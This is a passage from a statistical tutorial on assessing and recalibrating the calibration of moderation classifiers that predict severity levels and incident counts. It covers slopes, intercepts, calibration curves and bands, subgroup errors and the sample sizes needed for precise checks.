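The last term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, choosing level 1 as the reference would have produced a different model. Edlinger and colleagues estimate their multinomial slopes with the connecting coefficients fixed at 0, so their slopes also depend on the choice of reference level. Calibration-in-the-large does not, because it sets every slope to 1.

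Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, accept some dependence on the choice of reference level so that they can use a smaller model. They estimate one shift and one scale for each level except the reference, or eight numbers for five levels, and report that the choice of reference had little effect in practice. Their method needs only the predicted probabilities from the classifier. It also provides a single test of whether all eight numbers equal their ideal values, which compares the probability of the observed labels before and after recalibration.

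*How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) suggests approximating the multinomial slopes and intercepts by treating each category as a yes-or-no outcome, which is the per-level version. This is simpler, but the per-level slope for level 3 compares it with all other levels combined, while the multinomial slope compares it with level 0 alone.

#### Proportional odds

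The usual regression for ordered outcomes is more restrictive. It predicts the odds of reaching each threshold from a set of features x:

ln( P(y ≥ k) / P(y < k) ) = α_k + β · x

Under the proportional odds assumption, the intercept changes from one threshold to the next but the weights β do not. If an explicit threat in a message doubles the odds of level 1 or worse, it must also double the odds of level 4. This is a strong assumption for moderation, since a threat might make little difference to whether a hostile message breaks the rules but a large difference to whether it is an emergency.

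The recalibration regression for this model keeps the assumption:

ln( P(y ≥ k) / P(y < k) ) = α_k + ζ · L̂

Here L̂ is the model's own weighted sum of features, and a single slope ζ applies to every threshold. Suppose that on a scale with levels 0, 1 and 2, a threat actually doubles the odds of level 1 or worse and multiplies the odds of level 2 by eight. The fitted model must use one odds ratio for both thresholds, which might be four. Fitting the recalibration regression to the same data produces the same ratio, so the slope is 1. The per-threshold regressions give slopes of 0.5 for the first threshold, because ln 2 is half of ln 4, and 1.5 for the second. The model therefore overstates the effect of a threat at the first threshold and understates it at the second, even though the model-specific slope has the ideal value of 1.

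Edlinger and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations and concluded that the model-specific version is inappropriate for checking models that assume proportional odds. They recommend the per-level or per-threshold version instead. That version also suits safety classifiers when the person checking them does not know their internal form.

#### The flexible multinomial curve

All of these regressions assume straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Van Hoorde and colleagues also proposed a version that replaces each coefficient with a smooth curve s_kj estimated from the data:

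ln( P(y = k) / P(y = 0) ) = α_k + Σ_j s_kj( ln(p̂_j / p̂_0) )

The fitted model gives every message a recalibrated probability for each level, which the analyst plots against the original probability. For a yes-or-no outcome the points form a single curve, but with several levels they form a cloud. Two messages may both have a 20% predicted chance of level 4, with the other 80% on level 3 for one message and on level 0 for the other. The actual rate of level 4 could easily differ between these two kinds of message. Smoothing the cloud gives an average curve, and adding the probabilities of neighbouring levels gives plots for thresholds.

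Edlinger and colleagues also reduce the cloud to one number, the estimated calibration index. Their rescaled version divides the sum of squared gaps between original and recalibrated probabilities by what that sum would be if every recalibrated probability equaled the level's overall rate. The index is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree. Like ECE, it discards the direction of the errors, so it is better for comparing classifiers than for deciding how to correct one.

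### Expected severity and the spacing of levels

In this notation, expected severity is:

μ̂ = Σ k · p̂_k

Edlinger and colleagues use this number only to rank cases. To check its calibration, an analyst can use De Cock Campo's general regressions with an identity link:

E[y | μ̂] = α + ζ · μ̂

As in Mincer and Zarnowitz's regressions, α_c is the average observed level minus the average expected severity. Least squares can estimate average severity even though the grades don't follow a normal distribution, provided the standard errors allow for unequal variances. With the identity link, numbering the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3 doubles α_c and leaves the slope unchanged. Unequal spacing, however, changes how much each kind of mistake counts.

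#### Why correct thresholds guarantee a correct average

Replace the level numbers with any values s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3 and s_4. A message's value can be built up step by step, starting from s_0 and adding the next gap each time the message reaches another threshold:

s_y = s_0 + Σ (s_k − s_(k−1)) · [y ≥ k]

The sum runs over thresholds 1 to 4, and the square bracket is 1 if the message reaches level k and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the average under the predicted probabilities replaces each bracket with q̂_k:

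Σ s_k · p̂_k = s_0 + Σ (s_k − s_(k−1)) · q̂_k

With levels 0 to 4 every gap is 1, so expected severity is just the sum of the threshold probabilities. For the message described earlier, 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 2.4. Averaging both equations over the validation set and subtracting the first from the second gives:

average predicted value − average observed value = Σ (s_k − s_(k−1)) · (average q̂_k − observed rate of level k or worse)

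If the average predicted probability matches the observed rate at every threshold, every term on the right is 0, so the average expected severity is correct whatever values the levels have.

The equation also shows how errors at the thresholds affect average severity. If the classifier underestimates the probability at every threshold, its average severity is too low under any increasing set of values. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) reports an error of this kind for a numerical outcome. Comparing predicted and observed cumulative rates showed that one of its models, OrdBoost, made systematically low predictions because it put too much probability on low numbers of days. If some threshold errors are positive and others negative, the gaps between the values assigned to the levels determine whether the errors cancel.

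#### Two classifiers with the same expected severity

A correct average under one spacing of the levels doesn't imply correct thresholds. For example, in a set of 100 messages, 50 are at level 0 and 50 are at level 4. Classifier A gives each message a 50% chance of level 0 and a 50% chance of level 4. Classifier B gives each message a 100% chance of level 2. The last row of the table replaces the level numbers with harm weights of 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

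| Average over 100 messages | Observed | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity on the 0–4 scale | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At level 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| At level 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| At level 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Level 1 or worse | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Level 2 or worse | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Level 3 or worse | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Harm | 500 | 500 | 10 |

The calibration-in-the-large of expected severity is 0 for both classifiers, and neither has a slope, because each gives every message the same prediction. The per-level and per-threshold comparisons distinguish them. B's probabilities of 0 and 1 have no finite logit, so the analyst would have to compare the rates directly. If B instead left 1% on each of the other four levels, its expected severity would still be 2, and its α_c would be −4.6, −3.9, +3.9 and +4.6 at the four thresholds. B greatly overestimates the probabilities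 of reaching the first two thresholds and underestimates the last two by the same amounts, so the errors cancel in expected severity when the levels are equally spaced.

The harm weights reveal them, since B predicts only a fiftieth of the actual harm. With values of 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6, which rise faster at the lower levels, the error reverses, and B predicts an average of 4 when the observed average is 3. Whether B underestimates or overestimates severity therefore depends on the choice of weights, which the grades don't determine.

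Which classifier is better depends on the messages. If all 100 had been at level 2, both classifiers would again have had the right expected severity, but B would also have been right at every threshold, while A would have predicted an average harm of 500 when the true average was 10.

Steep weights also make the result depend on very small probabilities. Leaving 1% on each of the other levels raises B's expected harm from 10 to 20.6, and the 1% at level 4 contributes 10 of that total. A platform using such weights needs accurate probabilities for its rarest and most severe level, which usually has the fewest labelled examples.

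If the predicted average matches the observed average under every possible spacing of the levels, the thresholds are correct too. For example, raising the values of levels 3 and 4 by one raises the predicted average by the average q̂_3 and the observed average by the actual rate of level 3 or worse. The averages stay equal only if those two increases are the same. Checking calibration-in-the-large at all four thresholds is therefore equivalent to checking the average under every spacing.

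#### Correct averages with wrong predictions

The proof covers the average over all messages, so predictions for groups within them can still be wrong. In the 1,000-message example, every threshold is perfectly calibrated, and the predicted and observed average severity are both 0.90. But the three groups have expected severities of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25, while their observed averages are 0.60, 1.60 and 1.10. The identity-link slope is 1.38. If level 2 counts as 10 instead of 2, the overall average is still correct but the slope becomes 1.14, so the spacing between levels can affect the slope even when it doesn't affect calibration-in-the-large.

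The error in a similar example from Gneiting and Resin is harder to detect. The example uses the same three forecasts, but they are equally common and the outcome rates differ. Every level and every threshold is calibrated, and the regression for expected severity has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. But the groups with forecast expected severities of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25 have observed averages of 0.60, 1.30 and 1.10. Detecting this error requires a calibration curve for expected severity. Resin and colleagues define calibration of the mean as a separate property. They prove that changing the spacing between severity levels does not affect calibration at the thresholds as long as the order is preserved, but their result does not cover calibration of the mean.

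### Choosing a version for each decision

A platform that blocks everything at level 3 or worse acts on q̂_3, so it should check the slope and intercept for that threshold. Confusing level 3 with level 4 doesn't change what gets blocked, because the platform blocks both. If it also sends level 4 messages to an emergency team, it should check the slope and intercept for the level 4 threshold too.

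Per-level checks are better when each level leads to a different response, such as a warning label at level 1, an age restriction at level 2, removal at level 3 and a report to the police at level 4. Edlinger and colleagues likewise recommend per-level checks in medicine when each grade of disease calls for different treatment, and threshold checks when the doctor only has to decide whether the risk of reaching a certain grade is high enough to act.

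Expected values are useful for predicting totals, but the spacing between the numbers assigned to the levels must be defensible. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke warn that treating ordered levels as numbers can cause errors that the same analysis cannot reliably detect, and they recommend models designed for ordered categories. Their objection has less force when the numbers measure something real. If reviewers spend an average of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 30 minutes on messages at levels 0 to 4, those are the right values for predicting the review team's workload, and α_c is the average error in minutes per message. Harm weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are harder to defend because they express a judgment about how many mild violations are as bad as one severe one.

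Reporting the threshold errors alongside the expected value lets readers use their own severity weights. If they multiply each error by the difference between the weights of the two levels on either side of that threshold and add the results, they get the average error under the new weights without regrading the messages.

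## Errors that a good slope and intercept can hide

A model with a calibration-in-the-large of 0 and a slope of 1 has the right average and, broadly, the right spread. It can still be wrong about every account for which it predicts one incident. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The paper covers yes-or-no outcomes, but its definitions also work for average severities and counts.

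| Level | What has to be right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction | α_c = 0 |
| Weak | The average and the general spread | α_c = 0 and ζ = 1 |
| Moderate | The average outcome among cases with the same prediction | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The average outcome for every combination of features the model uses | Separate comparison for each combination |

Van Calster and colleagues call the second level of calibration, a correct slope and intercept, weak partly because two numbers can describe only a few shapes of curve. An ordinary logistic regression also always reaches this level on its own training data, even if it omits something important. They simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on a strong interaction between two predictors, then fitted a model without the interaction. Its slope and intercept were perfect, but a flexible calibration curve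 showed clear errors.

They recommend aiming for moderate calibration. Strong calibration requires the true model, which they think researchers could find only "in utopia", whereas moderate calibration is achievable and guarantees that using the model does no harm on average. Suppose a platform considers catching one violation worth four wasted reviews, so it reviews every message with a predicted violation probability of at least 20%. If the model is moderately calibrated, at least 20% of the messages at each reviewed score are violations, so those reviews are worthwhile. Fewer than 20% of the messages at each remaining score are violations, so reviewing them isn't worthwhile. The platform therefore does at least as well as it would by reviewing everything or nothing, which weak calibration doesn't guarantee.

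### A curved error with perfect numbers

This invented example has a problem that the slope does not detect, unlike the earlier account example, where the O/E was 1 but the slope was 0.75.

| Accounts | Predicted per account | Expected total | Observed total | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.25 | 200 | 250 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 250 | 5.00 |
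| 1,050 | | 600 | 600 | |

The Poisson recalibration regression gives α_c = 0 and ζ = 1 exactly, but in the middle group the model predicts twice as many incidents as occur, and in the other two it predicts too few. Raising the slope would improve the fit for the busiest accounts and worsen it for the quietest by the same amount, so the best-fitting slope stays at 1. A calibration curve would show the error because it would lie above the diagonal at both ends and below it in the middle.

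### What the slope measures

Researchers often report the slope without an intercept. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope". In 17 of them, the slope was the only measure of calibration.

Stevens and Poppe argue that the slope measures spread, the term Cox used in 1958, and does not by itself measure calibration. They illustrate this with a model that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home. Its slope in one validation dataset was 1.015. When they added 30 mmHg to every prediction, the model overestimated the difference for every patient, by between 4 and 60 mmHg, but the slope did not change.

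They also connect the slope to discrimination. Across 12 validations of a model for deep-vein thrombosis, the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the C-statistic and almost no correlation with the ratio of expected to observed cases. This is weaker evidence than the blood pressure example, because the 12 versions of the model shared most of their training data. The slope can also change while the C-statistic stays the same, because doubling the log-odds of every prediction halves the slope but doesn't change the ranking.

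Stevens and Poppe mainly criticize reporting the slope alone. They accept that a slope close to 1 indicates good calibration across the range of predictions if the intercept is close to 0, although the curved example shows that predictions can be miscalibrated even then. They also accept that a slope far from 1 means predictions are inaccurate for some groups. Their main recommendation is that researchers never report either the slope or the intercept as the only measure of calibration.

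Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the slope and intercept alongside a calibration curve with confidence limits, and Riley and colleagues also consider a smoothed curve essential. The slope is useful alongside the curve because it measures an error in spread, while the curve shows whether one number is enough to describe that error. Stevens and Poppe would prefer to rename the slope "the Cox slope", but researchers could still report it alone under that name.

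### Overfitting or a changed population

Researchers usually take a slope below 1 as a sign of overfitting, because models trained on too few cases tend to make predictions that are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues show this in a simulation where the model has the correct form and the population never changes. They fitted a model with four predictors to 100 patients and tested it on 10,000 new ones, which gave a slope of 0.80. When they trained the model on 10,000 patients instead, the slope was 1.00.

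A slope below 1 is a less reliable sign of overfitting when the test cases come from a different population. Suppose accounts that post links on one platform cause an average of 1.6 incidents a month and other accounts cause 0.1, and a classifier predicts exactly those numbers. On a second platform, where many ordinary users post links, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. Accounts that post links cause 4 times as many incidents as other accounts there, instead of 16 times as many, and since 4 is the square root of 16, the slope is 0.5. The classifier isn't overfitted, and more training data from the first platform wouldn't help.

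The slope can fall when the mix of accounts changes, even if each type of account behaves as before. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, describes three types of case, A, B and C, with average outcomes of 2, 6 and 10. A model predicts 2 for A and 8 for both B and C. If B and C are equally common, the prediction of 8 is right on average and the model is moderately calibrated. If B became three times as common as C, their combined average would fall to 7 and the slope with a log link would fall to 0.90. A strongly calibrated model would predict 6 for B and 10 for C, so the change in mix would not affect its calibration.

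Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, list both overfitting and differences between populations as causes of poor calibration. An analyst can help distinguish them by testing the classifier on cases from its original traffic that were not used in training. If the slope is 1 on those cases and 0.7 on a new platform, overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The new platform's accounts may differ, or its reviewers may count incidents differently. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new platform would then make more sense than training a simpler model.

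### Auto-calibration

Statisticians and insurers have a different name for moderate calibration. They call it auto-calibration and write it as:

E[Y | μ̂] = μ̂

If an insurer's prices have this property, each group of customers paying the same price covers its own claims on average, so no group subsidises another. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2025) equates this property with moderate calibration. Here the term covers only the mean, whereas Gneiting and Resin's stricter version covers the whole predicted distribution.

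An equivalent definition from Gatti makes it clear how little the slope and intercept check. A model is auto-calibrated if and only if

E[ (Y − μ̂) · h(μ̂) ] = 0

for every function h for which this average exists. With Poisson regression and a log link, finding α_c = 0 and ζ = 1 means that the equation holds in the validation data for two functions, h = 1 and h = ln μ̂. In the curved example, the observed totals minus the expected ones are +50, −100 and +50, and the values of ln μ̂ are −1.39, 0 and 1.39. Both sums are therefore 0. A function that equals 1 for the middle group and 0 for the others would give −100 and expose the error.

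An analyst could test many functions at once, but Gatti notes that such tests become less able to detect errors as the number of functions grows. Gatti instead proposes learning one good function, h, from the data. The analyst trains boosted decision trees on one part of the data and compares their predictions with the original model's. The function h is positive where the trees predict higher values than the original model and negative where they predict lower ones. The analyst then averages (Y − μ̂) · h(μ̂) over separate test cases and checks whether the result is further from 0 than chance would explain.

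On a synthetic dataset of 500,000 car insurance policies, Gatti's test detected miscalibration more often than an earlier test that checks the whole range of predictions. It won't always do better. If its trees don't find where the predictions are wrong, the test is still valid but may miss the error.

### Building a calibration band

A calibration band shows which predictions are wrong as well as whether there is a problem. The method of Delong and colleagues works as follows for the curved example:

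1. Sort the accounts by prediction and merge those with the same prediction. This leaves three groups, with 250, 100 and 250 incidents.
2. List every run of neighbouring groups. There are six: each group alone, the two neighbouring pairs and all three groups together.
3. Share out the allowed probability of error. Each run provides a lower and an upper limit, so a 95% band allows each of the 12 limits an error probability of δ = 0.05/12, or about 0.0042.
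4. Calculate the two limits for each run. If n accounts caused S incidents and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the limits are

   lower = q(δ; S) / n

   upper = q(1 − δ; S + 1) / n

q(δ; S) is the δ quantile of a gamma distribution with shape S and scale 1. If S is 0, the lower limit is 0. Each upper limit applies to the lowest group in its run and to all groups below it. Each lower limit applies to the highest group in its run and to all groups above it. Each group's final limits are the smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit that apply to it.

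The resulting band is 0.26 to 0.37 incidents for the quietest accounts, 0.38 to 0.65 for the middle group and 4.2 to 5.9 for the busiest. The predictions for these groups, 0.25, 1 and 4 respectively, all fall outside the band, even though the slope and intercept are perfect.

Other distributions need only a different formula in step 4. For negative binomial counts with mean m and variance m + m²/k, each limit is k · b/(1 − b). For the lower limit, b is the δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S and nk. For the upper limit, it is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and nk. With k = 1, the band for the 50 busiest accounts widens to about 3.4 to 7.8 and now includes the prediction of 4. For normally distributed outcomes, the limits are the average plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. Delong and colleagues also give explicit formulas for yes-or-no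 and gamma-distributed outcomes. The rest of the family requires a numerical search.

An insurance example from Delong and colleagues shows that a curved error can occur in real data. They fitted a Poisson regression with a log link to 678,007 French car insurance policies with 26,383 claims, then tested it on the same policies. This kind of regression always has an α_c of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own training data if exposure keeps a coefficient of 1. But when they sorted the policies into 5,000 bins and drew a 95% band, some predictions fell outside it. Recalibrating the model with isotonic regression brought them all inside, but they used the same claims to recalibrate the model and to test it, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

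### Presuming calibration and proving it

An analyst can use a calibration band for two opposite tests. In the usual test, the null hypothesis is that the model is calibrated, and the analyst rejects it if any predictions lie outside the band. In the opposite test, the null hypothesis is that the predictions are wrong by more than a tolerance ε, and the analyst rejects it only where the whole band lies within ε of the prediction.

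Suppose a model predicts one incident for each of 40 accounts, and the accounts cause 40 incidents. The 95% band for the true average per account is 0.71 to 1.36. The model passes the usual test because the band includes 1, but it fails the opposite test with a tolerance of 0.2 because the true average could be as high as 1.36. If 400 accounts with the same prediction cause 400 incidents, the band narrows to 0.90 to 1.10 and the model passes both tests.

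The usual test therefore favours a developer who collects little data, while the opposite test gives a reason to collect more. However, Delong and colleagues' version of the opposite test requires a narrow enough band for only some predictions. A platform that wants proof for all its accounts would have to require one across the entire range of predictions. It would probably also want a tolerance that varies with the prediction, since an error of 0.2 incidents is small for an account expected to cause ten but large for one expected to cause 0.05.

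Simulations by Delong and colleagues show that the usual test can miss a calibration error in most datasets. They generated datasets of 1,000 outcomes with true means from 10 to 15, then added 0.5 to every outcome without changing the predictions. The test detected the error in only 29% of the datasets. After they merged cases with the same prediction into six groups, it detected the error in 99.5%. When they added 0.5 only to the outcomes with a mean of 15, the detection rate was 0.3% before merging and 20% after. Merging is safe here because all the cases in a group have the same true mean. In real data, a bin usually mixes cases with different means, so the band's guarantee no longer strictly holds.

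### Errors that cancel between subgroups

These bands also rely on the assumption that sorting cases by prediction sorts them by true mean. Delong and colleagues point out that moderate and strong calibration are then equivalent. So the assumption rules out cases with the same prediction but different true means. Delong and Wüthrich consider a perfect ordering unlikely in practice, and it would fail if a classifier worked differently in two languages, as in this invented example.

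| Language | Accounts | Predicted per account | Expected total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 50 |
| A | 50 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 150 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 100 | 150 |

With the languages combined, the 1,000 accounts with a prediction of 0.2 cause 200 incidents and the 100 accounts with a prediction of 2 also cause 200, both as predicted. The slope is 1, α_c is 0 and the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. The model is moderately calibrated and would pass any test of auto-calibration that uses only predictions and outcomes. But α_c is −0.69 for language A and +0.41 for language B. The reviewers who read language B will have to handle 300 incidents instead of the predicted 200, and colleagues who read only language A cannot help them.

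The combined figures also depend on each language's share of the accounts. If language B grew from half of the accounts to three-quarters and the mix of predictions stayed the same, the overall O/E ratio would rise from 1 to 1.25 even though nothing had changed within either language.

A good slope and intercept can hide errors even when a model has no obvious defect in any one subgroup. Van Calster and colleagues took a correct model with four predictors, made two of its coefficients too large and the other two too small, and still obtained a perfect calibration curve. The errors appeared only when they compared predicted and observed rates for each combination of predictor values.

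Errors can also cancel between types of harm. Suppose a classifier predicts 300 spam incidents and 100 threats, and the platform records 350 and 50. The predicted total of 400 is right, but the platform needs half as many threat specialists as it planned for. Splitting the accounts by language might not reveal these errors, because every account's predicted total could be correct. The analyst has to calculate α_c and the slope separately for each type of harm.

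Riley and colleagues recommend checking calibration in important subgroups as part of assessing fairness. However, the number of subgroups has to stay small. Van Calster and colleagues used four predictors with three possible values each, which gave 81 combinations. In a validation sample of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person. Even with 10,000 patients for training and 10,000 for testing, the results for individual combinations did not all lie on the diagonal. A platform would do better to choose a few large subgroups in advance, such as the languages and types of harm that have their own review teams.

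Gatti offers a way to look for miscalibration in subgroups that nobody thought to check. When the test is for strong calibration, the function that multiplies the errors can depend on all of a case's features instead of only its prediction. If language were one of those features, the boosted trees could learn that predictions are too high in language A and too low in language B. The test gives one result for the whole model, so the platform would still need the O/E ratio for each language to decide how many reviewers to hire.

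## Simulation studies and the number of labelled cases needed

The observed averages in the worked examples so far had no sampling error. A real check uses a limited number of labelled cases, so its results vary by chance. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true averages, so the simulation shows how far the estimates can be from them.

### Simulated incident counts

De Cock Campo tested the recalibration regression for counts on a simulated population of one million cases, each with five features and a Poisson count whose true mean depended on all five. De Cock Campo drew 5,000 cases for training and 1,000 for validation, then fitted three regressions and three sets of boosted decision trees.

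| Model | Description | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Regression 1 | Correct form, all five features | Near 1 |
| Regression 2 | Three features, plus an interaction and a curve that the true model lacks | Below 1 |
| Regression 3 | One feature | Above 1 |
| Trees 1 | 1,600 trees with one split each, chosen by cross-validation | Near 1 |
| Trees 2 | 5,000 trees, each up to five splits deep | Below 1 |
| Trees 3 | 200 trees with one split each | Above 1 |

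De Cock Campo attributes the slopes below 1 to overfitting and those above 1 to underfitting, and this explanation is convincing for the trees. Each tree makes a small correction to the ones before it, so 200 trees stop before the predictions have spread out enough, and theirs ranged only from 0.1 to 0.3 incidents. With 5,000 deeper trees, the corrections continue until the model has learned noise.

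The explanation is weaker for the regressions. A Poisson regression with an intercept always has a slope of 1 on its training data, so leaving out four features makes its predictions less informative but not too narrow. The slope of regression 3 should therefore be close to 1 on new cases from the same population. The standard-error formula derived below gives a standard error of about 0.2 for each of regressions 2 and 3, so their slopes could easily differ from 1 by chance. Repeated validation samples would show whether chance explains the differences, but this demonstration used only one.

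De Cock Campo also estimated the calibration intercept and slope using the true means as the predictions. The estimates were only approximately 0 and 1, although no predictions could be better than the true means. The counts in any sample of 1,000 cases vary by chance, and this variation shifts the estimated intercept and slope.

The CalibrationCurves documentation gives numbers for a similar example, again with 5,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The calibration-in-the-large is 0.027 (95% confidence interval −0.137 to 0.183) and the slope is 0.983 (0.768 to 1.198). Both estimates are close to ideal, but the intervals are also consistent with an O/E ratio from 0.87 to 1.20 or a slope of 0.8. The width of the first interval implies that the 1,000 test cases had only about 150 incidents.

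### Curves where cases are sparse

De Cock Campo also drew a loess curve for each model. The curve for the true means followed the diagonal at low predictions but moved away from it at high ones, where cases were few and a handful of outcomes seemed to pull it away. The same happened with regression 1 and the best set of trees. Someone who didn't know the true means might have concluded that all three were wrong about the cases with the highest predictions.

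Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how much calibration curves for yes-or-no outcomes can vary between small validation studies. They assumed that a model predicting whether covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital gave exactly the right probabilities, and simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks from about 0 to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%. With 949 patients per study, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 2,137 patients, they differed by 5 to 10 points, an improvement that Riley and colleagues thought might not justify the extra cost.

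An analyst can use the same method for incident counts. They draw a random count for each account from a distribution whose mean is the classifier's prediction for that account, then plot the calibration curve. Repeating this 100 times shows how far the curve of a perfectly calibrated classifier would deviate from perfect calibration by chance.

The choice of distribution matters most for the busiest accounts. Suppose a model correctly predicts a mean of 16 incidents for each of ten accounts. With Poisson counts, their observed average will fall between about 13.5 and 18.5 in 95% of samples. With negative binomial counts and k = 1, the range is about 8 to 27. A calibration curve that reaches 25 for these accounts would therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration if the counts are Poisson, but weak evidence if they are negative binomial.

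### Simulated severity levels

Edlinger and colleagues simulated ordered outcomes in 20 scenarios. The true probabilities followed a multinomial logistic regression in 11 scenarios and a proportional odds model in the other nine. For each scenario, the researchers generated 200,000 cases, fitted several types of model and evaluated them on the same cases. With so much data, chance and overfitting have little effect, so a slope far from 1 means that the model has the wrong form.

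The table shows results for three equally common levels. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, in percentage points. "Even" means that each feature's average rises by equal steps from one level to the next.

| True form | Fitted model | Slope, lowest level | Slope, middle level | Slope, highest level | Model-specific slopes | Typical error |
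|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial, even | Proportional odds | 1.02 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Multinomial, uneven | Proportional odds | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| Multinomial, uneven | Stereotype | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.3 |
| Proportional odds | Multinomial | 0.99 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

The model-specific slopes are 1.00 in every row, even where the proportional odds assumption is wrong. The per-level slopes reveal that error but don't reliably indicate its size. The middle slope is 0.75 in both of the first two rows, although the typical error is six times larger in the second. Predictions for a middle level often cover a narrow range, so a small error can change the slope a lot.

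Per-level slopes can also miss a large error. The stereotype model in the third row is a compromise between the other two types, with a single set of feature weights that it rescales for each level. This rescaling brought every slope to 1.00, but the predictions for individual cases were still wrong by 6.3 points.

Wrongly choosing the multinomial model caused smaller errors than wrongly choosing the proportional odds model. The multinomial model's middle-level slope was about 1.3 to 1.4 in five of the nine proportional odds scenarios, but its probabilities were only slightly off. Edlinger and colleagues therefore generally recommend multinomial regression for predicting ordered outcomes if there is enough training data.

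#### How a middle-level slope turns negative

In one scenario with four levels, the proportional odds model had a negative calibration slope for the second level, meaning that cases with a higher predicted probability of that level were less likely to belong to it.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. In it, a threat doubles the odds of level 1 or worse and multiplies the odds of level 2 by eight. If half of all messages contain a threat, the best single odds ratio for the rates below is 3.3.

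| Messages | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, actual | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| No threat, predicted | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| Threat, actual | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Threat, predicted | 26% | 32% | 42% |

A threat halves the actual rate of level 1, because it moves many messages from level 1 to level 2 and fewer from level 0 to level 1. The model instead predicts a small increase. The probability of level 1 is the difference between two threshold probabilities, so the model's opposite errors at the two thresholds add up. The slopes for the two thresholds are poor but positive (0.58 and 1.74), while the slope for level 1 is about −5.3.

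#### Small training sets

For each main scenario, Edlinger and colleagues then trained the models on 200 samples of 100 cases and 200 samples of 500, and tested them on the 200,000 cases. When proportional odds held and the levels were equally common, the multinomial model's middle slope averaged 0.38 with 100 training cases and 0.90 with 500, compared with 1.38 in the large sample. Overfitting lowers the slope and the wrong model form raises it. With 500 cases these effects nearly cancelled, so the slope was close to the ideal value of 1 even though the model was still overfitted and had the wrong form.

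The advantage of the better model also depended on the amount of data. In the uneven multinomial scenario, the multinomial model had the correct form. With 100 training cases, however, its typical error was 10.5 points, hardly better than the proportional odds model's 11.0. With 500 cases, the errors were 4.5 and 8.2 points.

### Standard errors for incident counts

The precision of a calibration check depends on how much information each case provides. For yes-or-no outcomes, Pavlou and colleagues give the variances of the two estimates as:

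Var(α_c) = 1 / Σw

Var(ζ) = Σw / ( Σw · Σwx² − (Σwx)² )

Here x is the prediction on the logit scale, and each case has a weight w = p(1 − p), the variance of its outcome. For Poisson counts with a log link, x becomes ln μ̂ and w becomes μ, since the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The weights then add up to the expected number of incidents under the recalibrated model, which is the observed number O. The formulas simplify to:

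SE(α_c) ≈ 1 / √O

SE(ζ) ≈ 1 / (s · √O)

The quantity s is the standard deviation of ln μ̂ across incidents, so an account with ten incidents counts ten times. The slope is easier to estimate when s is larger, because the predictions are more spread out.

Pavlou and colleagues checked their formulas on 10,000 simulated datasets per setting. When the transformed predictions followed a normal distribution, the formulas were accurate to within about 4%, or 8% with only 50 events. They did not test the Poisson version, but it matches the example in the CalibrationCurves package. The coefficients in De Cock Campo's simulation imply that s is about 0.73. With 150 incidents, the formula then gives a standard error of 0.11 for the slope, and the package's confidence interval implies the same standard error.

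In outcome A of the earlier account example, with 650 incidents, s is 2.07 and the standard errors are 0.039 for α_c and 0.019 for the slope. If the same pattern had produced only 65 incidents, the standard errors would be 0.12 and 0.06. The 95% interval for the O/E ratio of 0.65 would run from 0.51 to 0.83, and the interval for the slope of 0.75 would run from 0.63 to 0.87. So 65 incidents would still be enough to detect both faults, because the faults are large and the predictions vary so widely.

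Most classifiers will have a narrower spread. The next table gives the approximate number of incidents needed to estimate a slope near 1, assuming Poisson counts.

| Example | Spread s | Incidents for 0.85 to 1.15 | Incidents for 0.9 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Cock Campo's regression 3 | 0.4 | 1,070 | 2,400 |
| CalibrationCurves example | 0.74 | 310 | 700 |
| Three groups of accounts | 2.07 | 40 | 90 |

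The spread makes no difference to the O/E ratio. Estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly 380 incidents for any classifier.

### What four severe incidents allow

Neither standard-error formula includes the number of accounts, so a check of a million accounts with four severe incidents is about as precise as a check of a thousand accounts with four severe incidents.

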